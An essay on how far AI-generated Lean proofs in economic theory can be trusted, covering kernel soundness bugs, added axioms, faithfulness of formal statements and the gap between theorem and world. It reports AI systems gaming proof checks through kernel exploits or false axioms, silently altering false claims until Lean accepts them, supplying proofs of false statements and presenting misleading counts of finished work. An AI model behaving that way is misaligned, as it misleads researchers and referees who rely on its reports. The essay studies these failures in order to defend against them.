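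### Four premises

The case for relying on a formal proof by an AI has four premises:

1. The kernel is sound, so whatever it accepts follows from the foundational axioms in use.
2. Nobody has added a foundational axiom to Lean's usual three.
3. No part of the proof is missing.
4. The formal statement says what the theorist meant.

Premises 1 to 3 guarantee that the formal statement is a theorem, even if parts of the code look odd. A critic of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis objected in November 2026 that one property defined along the way was trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) explains that the final statement has no hypotheses, so if a sound kernel accepts its proof, it follows from the axioms whatever the intermediate definitions mean. A referee in economics can likewise skip the lemmas and read only the theorem and the definitions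 it depends on, which is the only way to test premise 4.

### Kernel bugs

Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five kernel bugs that could let a false statement pass. AI helped find all five. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe the fixes.

Two safeguards limited the damage. Comparator, a tool from Lean FRO, replays an untrusted proof in a sealed environment and checks that it proves a given statement using only permitted axioms. Nanoda is a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

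| Fixed | Found by | What the faulty kernel did | What still caught a bogus proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Let a malicious program running beside it slip in a false proof | Comparator |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Skipped a check on some complicated definitions | An up-to-date nanoda, but not comparator alone |
| September 14 | OpenAI's internal models | Gave answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Nanoda |
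| September 14 | OpenAI's internal models | Misjudged whether something was a proposition | Probably lean4lean, a third kernel; nanoda had the same bug |
| September 14 | OpenAI's internal models | Corrupted its own memory when a counter overflowed | Any kernel that does not run on Lean's own software |

Kumar's example was a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of what happened. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof used both. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that same part. Nanoda's bug already had a fix by then, and Lean's developers issued theirs within an hour of the report. Lean4lean shared the bug in Lean's kernel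 because its author had copied that part of the design. A second kernel is therefore most useful if it was written independently and the user keeps it up to date.

An honest mistake, such as a sign error in a proof about auctions, is very unlikely to get through in this way. The three September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and the July ones needed a program written to bypass the usual checks. The worry is an AI system that looks for any way to get its proof accepted. Rute (2025) observed that such exploits had been rare as of December, but models have since found them when asked, so it makes sense to check an AI's proof with at least two current kernels. *A trace costs one quantifier* (2026), a paper on the complexity of a class of games, shows how little work this takes for the reader. Its main theorem passes nanoda and Lean's own re-checker, and one command runs comparator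 on it.

Sometimes the kernel never receives the proof. AI systems often send their proof steps to Lean through an interface called Lean REPL. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that an old version of this interface did not use the kernel to check some steps, so it accepted proofs that Lean itself rejected.

### Added axioms and missing proofs

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed a very short proof, complete with Lean's blue check marks, of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. The fault was in an axiom the proof relied on, not in Lean's kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by running a compiled program and adds an axiom stating that the program's answer is right. For one function that splits text, the compiled program and the mathematical definition disagreed, so the axiom was false. Anyone who used Lean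 to list the proof's axioms would have seen it.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) also uses `native_decide` in its analysis of a trading card game. A Python program proposes equilibria, and Lean confirms them in exact fractions with this command. Readers therefore have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. A slower command, `decide`, would avoid this by having the kernel repeat the calculation. Relying on the compiler is a small risk for an ordinary table of win rates, but it should be stated with the result.

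*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* tests all 56 of its declarations for new axioms, but its theorem about games like the stag hunt rests on an assumption that no such test would reveal. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each is safer hunting hares alone. The theorem says that if players can commit themselves through a trusted intermediary, stating an intention to cooperate is never worse than the alternative. This assumes that players really intend what they state. The study names this assumption and defines it separately, with one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't, which proves that the assumption can be met but isn't always true.

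An added axiom can be legitimate. Rute mentions a set of test problems that uses added axioms, and he accepts that an author might assume an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalize. But he thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns that the command that lists axioms is ordinary interface code, which can have bugs. Comparator is safer because it checks the axioms itself.

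Missing proofs are easier to detect because the placeholder "sorry" appears in the list of axioms. Klingner and colleagues rejected any answer that contained it. Claude Opus 4.7 used it often, which they interpreted as a willingness to admit defeat. Using "sorry" is better than falsely claiming success, but a person still has to notice it.

A count of finished proofs can mislead even if none contains a "sorry". In one project reviewed in *ProofVMM* (2026), an AI agent had proved 21 supporting theorems, all correct, but none was a step toward the main result, which was still unproved. The agent had spent several turns on lemmas about the wrong object because it had misread what the number 1,152 stood for.

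### When no formal proof appears

A theorem can be true even if every attempt to formalize its proof fails. Klingner and colleagues let models revise each proof up to 32 times in response to Lean's error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on a sample of 50 competition problems, proving 92%, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best on 50 problems that depended on newly introduced definitions, proving 86%. Across all the models, over half of the errors were misused commands, bad syntax, unfinished proofs, or models giving up or returning no answer, none of which is evidence about whether a theorem is true.

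A derivation in economics may fail to check in Lean because Lean's libraries lack a standard theorem it uses, so the failure doesn't show that the claim is false. Showing that requires a proof of the claim's negation, usually by counterexample. *Smart Scaffolding* (Aldighieri, 2026) presents a system for economic theory that searches for a counterexample to every lemma it has supposedly proved.

### Checks without a kernel

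Many AI-derived results in economics have no formal proof, so readers depend on other checks. In June 2026, Koren compared three such checks on a single problem in grading. A grade depends on both the student's ability and the course, so students can gain by picking easy courses, and instructors can attract students by grading leniently. Joshua Gans and Scott Kominers had proposed a statistical adjustment for this. Koren asked for a system of payments or other incentives that would make the manipulation unprofitable.

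| Workflow | Who or what checked the work | Result | What the check changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Claude Opus 4.8 checked its own proof | Credits for students whose course choices make grades easier to compare | Nothing, though Claude noted some limitations |
| Adversarial pair | OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude, Koren judged its objections, and simulations tested the results | Payments that remove an instructor's gain from lenient grading | Three false claims withdrawn |
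| Multi-agent project | A reviewer agent could reject work, with help from Codex and numerical tests | Several schemes that use no money | One part rejected, one theorem narrowed |

Claude's most instructive mistake in the adversarial pair was to claim that the payments in a scheme against lenient grading could always add up to zero, so that the university would not need to subsidize them. Suppose an instructor with a share s of the students gains log s from it. The scheme charges the instructor log s and pays back an amount h that depends only on how the others grade, so lenient grading brings no extra gain.

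An example with two instructors shows that the payments can't cancel in every situation. Each instructor gets half the students if they grade alike, and a lenient instructor gets three quarters against a strict one. For the payments to cancel, the two instructors' h must add up to log s₁ + log s₂ in every situation. Each h depends only on what the other instructor does, so the same four values of h appear in the two situations where they grade alike and in the two where they differ. The sum of h over each pair of situations must therefore be the same. But canceling the payments requires a sum of 2 log(1/2 × 1/2), or about −2.77, when they grade alike and 2 log(3/4 × 1/4), or about −3.35, when they differ.

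Codex proved this for any number of instructors. It also found a counterexample to Claude's claim that a version of the statistical adjustment removes the advantage of easy courses in every sample. The adjustment removes it only on average, because each student's adjusted grade also depends on other students' luck. The third false claim was that the adjustment had to leave out a student's own results to remove the advantage on average. The ordinary adjustment already removed it on average.

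A kernel would have blocked the first two claims if someone had stated them formally. It might well have missed the third, a comment on why the construction was needed, because a formal proof that the construction works would have been correct without testing the comment.

The single pass gave the most polished paper, and it was the only one of the three with no numerical check. The multi-agent project's paper had many steps marked as unproved, so a reader could at least see what was still open. Koren describes this as a demonstration, since one person ran one example with one pair of models. The workflows also ended up solving different versions of the problem, so it is hard to attribute the differences between the papers to the checking alone. Codex also raised false alarms, such as objections to standard conventions, and Koren had to separate them from the real errors, which required following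 the algebra.

Weinhold passed drafts between ChatGPT and Claude 40 to 50 times, and each caught many of the other's mistakes. Then a fresh ChatGPT session, told to look for fatal flaws, found one that both had missed. The proof used the time at which the farmer runs out of money when nobody competes for the land, but the money lasts longer when a rival buys some of the parcels the farmer wanted. In Lean, these two times would have been different quantities, and the proof could not have substituted one for the other without an argument that they are equal. The repaired proof was simpler and had a larger margin for error, but a later audit found another flaw in the companion theorem.

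Aldighieri reports a better record for a system in which one model reviews another's proofs. In 577 sessions on one existence theorem, no wrong proof survived review, and most attempts ended with a report that the approach had failed. In another project, however, a false statement got through the review of a submitted proof. Review by a second model evidently removes many errors, but nobody knows how many remain.

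### Proofs of false theorems

If the kernel and axioms are sound and no proofs are missing, a proof assistant will not accept a false statement, however many times a model tries. In ordinary prose, a model can argue convincingly for a false statement. Koren cites BrokenMath, a 2025 test in which the best model supplied proofs for about 29% of the false statements it received.

BrokenArXiv, a newer test described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, alters claims from recent research papers to make them false and asks models to prove them. NBot (2026), an automated news digest, reported in April that leading models accepted about 60% of the false claims. This is thin evidence, and BrokenMath uses different problems, so the figure doesn't show that models have become worse. *Euston* (2026) points out that if every statement in such a test is false, a model that always answers "false" gets a perfect score.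 That score wouldn't show whether the model can tell true statements from false ones, which a referee needs it to do.

In May 2026, Toda tried using AI models as referees. He and a coauthor had just published a counterexample to a proposition in Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. Tirole argued that as the value of an economy's rents (here, a stream of dividends) shrinks towards zero, its interest rate must approach the level it would have without them. His argument overlooks the possibility that capital falls to zero while the interest rate rises without limit.

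Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Refine all endorsed the result at first, although ChatGPT 5.5 Pro said the proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda pointed to the doubtful step, ChatGPT Pro agreed with him, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample different from his. It also found the flaws in two other papers from his opening question alone, but corrections to those papers had been public for years, and it may have seen them in training. Toda concludes that an economist with a good model can already do better than ordinary refereeing if the economist knows where to look. Stronger models have since appeared and may need less help.

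Someone who formalized Tirole's proof in a proof assistant such as Lean would not need that hint, because Lean would not accept the sentence about the interest rate without a proof. Formalizing a whole paper takes far more work than asking a chatbot, but it forces the person doing it to examine steps that readers had passed over for 40 years.

### What reviewers ask for

The Rome workshop's organizers accepted results produced entirely by AI, but expected human authors to have checked them and to vouch for them. Authors also had to describe in their submissions how they had used AI. Weinhold takes responsibility for her paper's claims, but she could not have promised that she had checked the proofs.

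Toda says some journals forbid referees to upload submissions to AI models because the companies might train on unpublished work. He thinks such bans are hard to enforce and suggests that authors post their papers publicly before submitting them. After conditionally accepting Toda's paper on Tirole, the editor at *Econometrica* ran it through Refine and asked the authors to respond to the report, which was sophisticated but contained mistakes. Toda's main argument for using AI is that few referees read proofs. Ten people evaluated another of his papers for four journals, and as far as he could tell, none had read the proof, which turned out to be wrong.

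Referees could check a formal proof without reading it. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) comes with about 3,700 lines of Lean that its author produced with Claude Opus 4.7. An appendix includes instructions for referees to run comparator on the code and lists the theorem in the code that corresponds to each numbered result in the paper.

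## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A list that pairs each numbered result in a paper with a theorem in the code helps a referee only if the two mean the same thing. A formal statement is faithful if it says what the paper's author meant. The kernel cannot certify this because it receives only a formal statement and a proof. Someone could write out the paper's meaning in Lean and use the kernel to compare the two versions, but they would then have to check the new version against the paper. A person or a language model therefore has to read the prose alongside the code and decide whether they match.

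A formal statement can differ from what was meant because the translation is wrong, because the source omits a convention that experts take for granted, or because the source itself is wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of problems stated in Lean, distinguishes these three cases. Contributors had fixed 291 unfaithful statements, more than four-fifths of which were wrong translations of accurate prose.

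### Three faulty versions of Arrow's theorem

An AI system asked to state and prove Arrow's theorem in Lean might make a small mistake in the statement. Lean would catch some such mistakes but not others.

The system might put "there is" and "for every" in the wrong order. To keep things simple, suppose that neither the ballots nor society's ranking contain ties. A dictator is then a voter j such that, at every profile p and for every pair, society ranks x above y only if j does:

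∃ j, ∀ p, ∀ x y, (x P y → x Pⱼ y)

Now move "there is a voter j" to the end:

∀ p, ∀ x y, ∃ j, (x P y → x Pⱼ y)

An AI system could prove in Lean that, for every profile and every pair, society ranks x above y only if some voter does, and call the result Arrow's theorem. The proof is short because the claim follows from unanimity. If no voter ranked x above y, they would all rank y above x, and society would have to do the same. The voter can be different each time, so nobody needs any special power. The Borda count with ties broken alphabetically, for example, has this property but no dictator.

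Another slip makes the hypotheses contradict each other. Suppose the system copies Nipkow's version of weak Pareto, in which higher numbers mean better alternatives, but writes `≤` for the first `<`:

`(∀ i. P i a ≤ P i b) ⟶ F P a < F P b`

If a and b are the same alternative, every voter ranks it at least as high as itself, so society would have to rank it strictly above itself, which is impossible. No rule meets this condition, so the theorem that every rule meeting the conditions has a dictator is now vacuously true. The same hypotheses would also prove that no such rule has a dictator. Wiedijk's similar slip was easier to notice because he had weakened both sides of the condition, which made the theorem false.

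The system might also forget to say that there are finitely many voters. This is easy to do with definitions like those of Bei and colleagues, which allow any collection of voters. With infinitely many voters, Arrow's theorem is false. To see why, call some groups of voters large, according to these rules:

- The whole electorate is large, and no single voter is.
- If a group is large, the rest of the electorate is not, and if it isn't, the rest is.
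- The voters who belong to both of two large groups form a large group.
- Any group that contains a large group is large.

The axiom of choice, which Lean assumes, guarantees that such a classification exists when the electorate is infinite. Let society rank x above y whenever the voters who do so form a large group. This satisfies unanimity because the whole electorate is large, and it satisfies independence because only the voters' comparisons of x with y matter. If one large group ranks x above y and another ranks y above z, the voters who belong to both groups rank x above z, so society does too and there are no cycles. Nobody is a dictator, because any voter who disagrees with everyone else loses. The classification is impossible when the electorate is finite. The group of everyone except voter 1 would be large, as would the group of everyone except voter 2, and so on. No voter belongs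 to all these groups, so the empty group would have to be large.

Of the three slips, Lean catches only the one that makes the statement false, because it will never accept a proof of a false statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out more generally that tests for falsity cannot distinguish the intended statement from a true but unintended one. *Sage* (2026) lists dropped constraints and vacuous placeholders among the faults that Lean's error messages never reveal.

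### How Garg's project reviews statements

Garg's agents write the formal statements themselves, so his project needs another way to catch such slips. Garg has the agent prepare a compact file of definitions and theorem statements for each paper, and the review starts from that file. For the paper by Lipton and co-authors on dividing goods, the file has 303 lines, while the paper's whole folder has 80,496.

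A language model that has not seen the paper then translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. The paper is withheld because a model that knew the intended meaning might read it into the code. Another model compares the translation with the paper's wording and records a match, a mismatch or uncertainty. A further audit covers all the statements together, because the item-by-item comparison had missed cases where the meaning shifted from one statement to the next.

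People can record their own verdicts on a dashboard that shows the paper's wording, the Lean code and the translation back into mathematics. If an agent later changes the Lean statement, the dashboard marks the verdict as out of date. By July 2026 the dashboard had only ten human reviews, all for the paper on rating systems, which has 27 statements. The reviewer was unsure about two of the ten. The other 23 papers had no human reviews. The project has since made the job easier by adding guidance to *AppliedModelingLib* on which files auditors should read and in what order, starting with the validation report and a memo on every change from the source.

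In the meantime the project relies on models, and in July all of them were agents of Codex, the system that had written the Lean. Garg warns that the judge may repeat the translator's mistakes. Suppose the translator gets 10 statements in 100 wrong and the judge misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one wrong statement goes undetected. If the judge shares the translator's misreading in half of the ten cases, five or six go undetected.

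A judge from another company may not solve this. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, required both an OpenAI model and a Google model to approve each translation. They caution that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same errors. Swapped quantifiers may be especially hard for models to notice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39 out of 1 at finding errors in quantifiers or indexing, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.33.

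### Definitions out of sight

A reader can miss a problem even in a short file of statements, because the terms may be defined elsewhere. One theorem in the ratings paper is that the squared bias of a product's rating is a convex function of the product's quality. In Lean, the conclusion begins with `EconCSLib.Statistics.JensenConvex`. The name looks right, but the statement is faithful only if the shared library defines `JensenConvex` correctly, and people do not routinely check that library.

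A function is convex if, between any two points, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins them. If the definition tested only the two end points, where the graph and the line always meet, every function would count as convex and the theorem would be empty. A model translating the statement back into mathematics might write "convex" without reading the definition. Both verdicts that the human reviewer left uncertain were about shared definitions of this kind.

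Reading a formal definition isn't always enough to tell whether it is correct. Garg prints his library's definition of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, and admits that he can't easily tell whether the definition is right. He hopes that one person can check a shared definition for everyone who uses it, but most of his intended users can't read Lean well enough to check one.

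Bei and colleagues avoid much of this because people check their definitions. But this is slow because few people know both Lean and economics well enough to do it. Garg describes the two projects as opposite ends of a trade-off between speed and human curation.

### How often statements are unfaithful

Hand-written statements are often wrong as well. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing formal statements of the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They reviewed each one in depth for wrong edge cases and missing hypotheses. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the results, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations.

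The audit found another seven papers in which the published theorem was false because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One inequality, for instance, cannot hold in the smallest case, where its logarithm is zero. The missing 0 < q < 1 in the ratings paper is the same sort of gap. The researchers fixed everything the models had found, and nobody had reported another unfaithful statement by October.

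Other collections have similar faults. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were still sensible problems at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems.

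Zhang and colleagues measured how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote code that Lean could read for 87.2% of them, but both judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that Lean could read but the judges had rejected, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors. One of these errors closely resembles the swapped quantifiers. The textbook required a function to turn every loop into a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version required only that for every loop there is some loop that can shrink to a point, which is always true.

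Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages helped, but it also led to more translations that looked right and weren't. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, of which the judges rejected nine. With the error messages, it produced 203, of which the judges rejected 76. Repeatedly revising a translation until Lean accepts it may change the theorem it states.

Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge for this test, accepted translations of about 83% of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which worked without tools. Two other AI reviewers then looked at the 54 translations it had rejected and found only four real errors. The rest were mostly mistakes by the judge or problems with the textbook statements. As translators improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are real errors. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations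 and rejects 10% of correct ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. The result is encouraging, but nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

Research papers are harder to translate than textbook exercises because their terms depend on earlier definitions. An economics paper, for example, may define its own equilibrium on page 5 and use it on page 30. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested smaller open models on graduate textbooks, and the models correctly translated at most 9.8% of theorem statements and 16.7% of definitions. For the items with the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best model got 2.6% right. Current frontier models would surely score higher, but longer chains are probably harder for them too.

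Context also causes trouble for models acting as judges. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave models 460 pairs of informal and formal statements with the surrounding definitions, and asked them to mark which phrases correspond. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whether a pair was faithful were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful pairs, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Someone who fixes a defect found by a model should therefore run the check again.

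When Feng and colleagues withheld the context, some pairs became impossible to judge. Astra flagged this in only 28.2% of cases and usually added an assumption in the others. Garg's judge has a similar limitation, since it compares one statement at a time without access to the rest of the paper.

Human reviewers disagree too. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of a sample of 59 translations by another AI system. In one dispute, two reviewers rejected and one accepted the translation of a theorem in which a required property was part of an object's type and so didn't appear among the conclusions. Economists would face the same question with Nipkow's version of Arrow's theorem, where unrestricted domain and social ordering are part of the type of the social welfare function F.

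None of these studies measured translations of economics papers, for which Garg's own experience is the nearest evidence.

### When a false claim becomes a true theorem

Translation errors do the most harm when the original claim is false. A faithful translation of a false claim is also false, so no proof of it will pass. An AI system told to keep going until Lean accepts something can then give up or change the statement. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for changing the false statement into a true one.

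An agent formalizing Tirole's 1985 proposition about asset bubbles, for example, might add the assumption that the interest rate stays below some limit, which would exclude the case Tirole overlooked. Lean could then accept a proof, and somebody might announce that a computer had confirmed Tirole's proposition.

*LeanSide* (2026) provides some evidence on how often translators alter mistaken claims. The system translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out an operation needed to make two matrices compatible. Lean could not process the step as written, so the system's repair loop fixed the student's mistake.

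A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI system produces 100 claims in economic theory, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. The system formalizes 63 of the true ones faithfully and fails on the other seven. The kernel never makes a mistake. Some of the false claims still get through because the system has altered their statements:

| Share of false claims that get through | Accepted results | Original claim false | Error rate |
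|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 40% | 75 | 12 | 16% |

A reader who trusted every accepted result would be wrong about one in 22 at the lower rate and nearly one in six at the higher. If false claims got through as often as *LeanSide* mistranslated incorrect steps, about 8% of accepted results would be wrong. This estimate is rough because a mistranslation of an incorrect step may also be false.

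The error rate also depends on how many of the claims were false. Only 10 of the 100 might be false, for example, and the system might formalize 81 of the 90 true ones. If it also let through 40% of the false claims, 4 of the 85 results would be wrong, an error rate under 5%. Formal checking is therefore riskier for a large batch of an AI system's conjectures than for theorems that experienced authors already have good reason to believe.

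### Fixing the statement before the proof

The most direct remedy is for people to write and check the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. The system looking for the proof then can't adjust the statement to fit its proof. The models tested by Klingner and colleagues worked under the same restriction.

*Formal Conjectures* has served this purpose for major results. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, the collection already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed the counterexample. OpenAI likewise used the collection's statement for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and changed only technical details such as notation. But writing a statement in advance doesn't guarantee that it is right. The collection's version of one problem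 posed by Erdős had an unintended extra hypothesis. An AI system solved the problem with a proof that happened not to use that hypothesis.

Bei and colleagues' formal open problems could play the same role in economics. A theorist exploring with an AI system often doesn't know in advance what the theorem will be, but can still fix the definitions. If people have settled what "dictator" or "equilibrium" means and the system is not allowed to change it, they have much less to check afterwards.

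### Testing the statement

People can also test a statement as programmers test software, by trying it on cases where they know the answer. *Formal Conjectures* has 2,144 test statements of this kind, more than a quarter of its total. Simple tests would distinguish all three faulty versions of Arrow's theorem from the real one. Answers that differ from those for the intended theorem are in bold:

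| Test | Intended theorem | Quantifiers swapped | Hypotheses contradictory | Finiteness dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Lean accept a proof? | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Does a dictatorship meet the hypotheses? | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Does the Borda count have a "dictator", as defined? | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| Is the theorem false with only two alternatives? | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes |

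The last test works because any correct proof of Arrow's theorem needs a third alternative. It catches both mistakes that Lean would accept, and the person running it doesn't need to know what went wrong.

Looking for an example that satisfies the hypotheses is the standard way to detect a vacuous theorem, but in an impossibility theorem the lack of an example is the whole point. The right test for Arrow's theorem is to drop one condition at a time and show that some rule satisfies the other four:

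| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | Always return voter 1's ranking |
| Weak Pareto | Ignore the ballots and always return the same ranking |
| Independence | The Borda count |
| Social ordering | Pairwise majority voting |
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority voting, allowing only profiles where it produces a ranking |

If weak Pareto contained the slip with `≤`, every candidate rule would fail the test, including the first, third and fifth of these, and the formalizer would soon suspect the condition itself.

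In their AI audit, Browning and colleagues told the models to try special cases of the definitions and theorems, and to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would suggest that the statement was wrong. Looking for a simple proof would have exposed the swapped quantifiers, because a three-line proof of Arrow's theorem would be unexpected.

### Comparing two formalizations

Another remedy is to have two people or two unrelated systems translate the paper separately, and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. However, once both theorems have been proved, they are trivially equivalent, because any two true statements imply each other. A proof of equivalence alone therefore doesn't show that the two versions mean the same thing. Arrow's theorem is equivalent in this sense to the version with swapped quantifiers, and to 1 + 1 = 2.

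Comparing the definitions is more informative. A researcher can try to prove in Lean that any voting rule has a dictator under one definition exactly when it has one under the other. The definition with swapped quantifiers would fail this test, with the Borda count as a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues took a different precaution and required each proof of equivalence to make real use of the statement it started from. Their automated search proved 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent, including 67 pairs that were written differently. The other 70 remained unsettled, since a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ.

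The comparison can also reveal a judge's errors. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one newer model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent. But if both translators misread the paper in the same way, their definitions will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

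## Modelling assumptions and the step from theorem to world

Suppose a town council has to choose one of three sites, A, B and C, for a new school. A newspaper columnist writes that the council's vote can't reflect its members' wishes, because Arrow proved that no fair way of voting exists. Let the formal statement of Arrow's theorem be faithful, and let several kernels have accepted its proof. The columnist's argument still needs more than the theorem:

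1. The theorem's assumptions hold well enough in the council.
2. Whenever the assumptions hold, so does the conclusion.
3. The theorem's terms match things one can observe in the council, such as the rankings on members' ballots.
4. So the conclusion holds in the council.

A proof assistant supports only the second line. The first and third need evidence about the council. The words "well enough" raise another difficulty, because a proof covers only cases where the assumptions hold exactly.

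### Single-peaked preferences

The council may not need unrestricted domain, Arrow's condition that a rule must handle every profile. Suppose the three sites lie along a road in the order A, B, C, and the council's three members rank them ABC, BCA and CBA. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite and likes the other sites less the further they lie from it in either direction. Members 2 and 3 prefer both B and C to A, and members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so majority rule ranks the sites BCA, without a cycle.

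The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why this is not a coincidence. Suppose an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences are lined up by their favourite sites, and M is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone further right prefer M to any site on its left, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to sites on its right, so M beats every other site. If M is removed, preferences over the remaining sites are still single-peaked, so the same argument gives the second place, and so on down the ranking. Majority rule also meets Arrow's other conditions, so his theorem is no obstacle for a council whose members always have preferences like these.

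Condorcet's cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB) differs from this profile only in the last ranking, where A and B swap places. If each member votes only for a favourite, every site gets one vote in both cases, and nobody can tell from the votes whether the majority has a consistent ranking or a cycle. The third line of the columnist's argument then fails, because the theorem is about complete rankings and the council has recorded only first choices.

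When voters rank all three sites, their preferences are single-peaked along some line exactly when at least one site is never ranked last. Among thousands of voters, somebody will probably rank each site last, so a large electorate will usually fail this condition, but this may not matter. Suppose the council polls 100 residents, and 40 rank the sites ABC, 25 BCA, 30 CBA and five CAB. The last five put B at the bottom, so preferences aren't single-peaked, but B still beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35. A cycle appears only if more than ten of the 35 residents who like C best put B last. In this example, "well enough" therefore means that no more than ten of them do, and the council can check this by asking residents for their rankings.

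The columnist could reply that a voting rule has to last, and that future councils may disagree in other ways. This is a good reason to care about unrestricted domain, but it changes the claim. The theorem shows that no rule can meet the other four conditions for every possible set of preferences, which doesn't imply that anything went wrong in the vote on the school.

Some theorems need no evidence about the world because they are about other theories. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls such work conceptual exploration. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, gives Arrow's theorem as an example. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had thought it possible to derive a ranking of social states from individuals' preferences, and one can read the theorem as showing that their approach was incoherent. For that purpose, a checked proof of a faithful statement is nearly the whole argument. But most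 economic models are supposed to explain something outside economics.

### A market where nothing sells

Sugden's main example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. In a version with round numbers, each car is worth between $0 and $20,000 to its owner, with all values equally common. A buyer values any car 50% more than its owner does, so every sale could benefit both sides. But only the owner knows how good the car is.

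At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p. This is true at every price, so nothing sells. If owners knew as little about their cars as buyers do, cars would sell normally.

Akerlof's proof takes a few lines, and Lean could check it easily. But Akerlof wanted to persuade readers that trade in real markets shrinks when sellers know more than buyers. Sugden points out that the proof establishes what happens when everything else is fixed at the values in the model, while this broader claim is about all the other values those things might have. The broader claim can't be deduced from the model. Adding every assumption to it as a condition would make it true, but it would then apply only to a market exactly like the model, and no such market exists.

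Economists and philosophers disagree about what can fill this gap, and so about how much a verified theorem is worth.

### Friedman on prediction

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. The formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², is exact only in a vacuum. It works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. People can use it for the ball because its predictions are accurate enough, without first deciding whether the air is nearly a vacuum. In the same way, firms may behave as if they had calculated the most profitable output, just as an expert billiard player shoots as if they had solved the equations of motion. Friedman thought that important theories usually have assumptions that describe the world very inaccurately, because such theories explain a lot while leaving out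 most of the detail.

If Friedman is right, a verified proof matters because it shows that the theory implies the prediction. Without that link, a successful prediction wouldn't support the theory, and a failed one might reflect only an error in the algebra. But the proof can't replace the test, and it can't identify cases like Friedman's falling feather, where the theory's assumptions are too inaccurate for its predictions to hold.

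A correct theorem can fail to predict what people do, as the following game shows. Two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and then the player who named more pays $5 to the player who named less. If your opponent names $300, you earn more by naming $299, because you end up with $304. The same reasoning applies to every amount above $180, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $180. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, Rubinstein (2006) posed this game online to lecture audiences at nine universities in six countries. Only 13% chose $180, while 56% chose $300. The pattern was similar everywhere, and Rubinstein knew of no game-theoretic model that explained it. The theorem is still true, but the assumption that players care only about their own final payoff failed, or the assumption that they reason their way to an equilibrium did.

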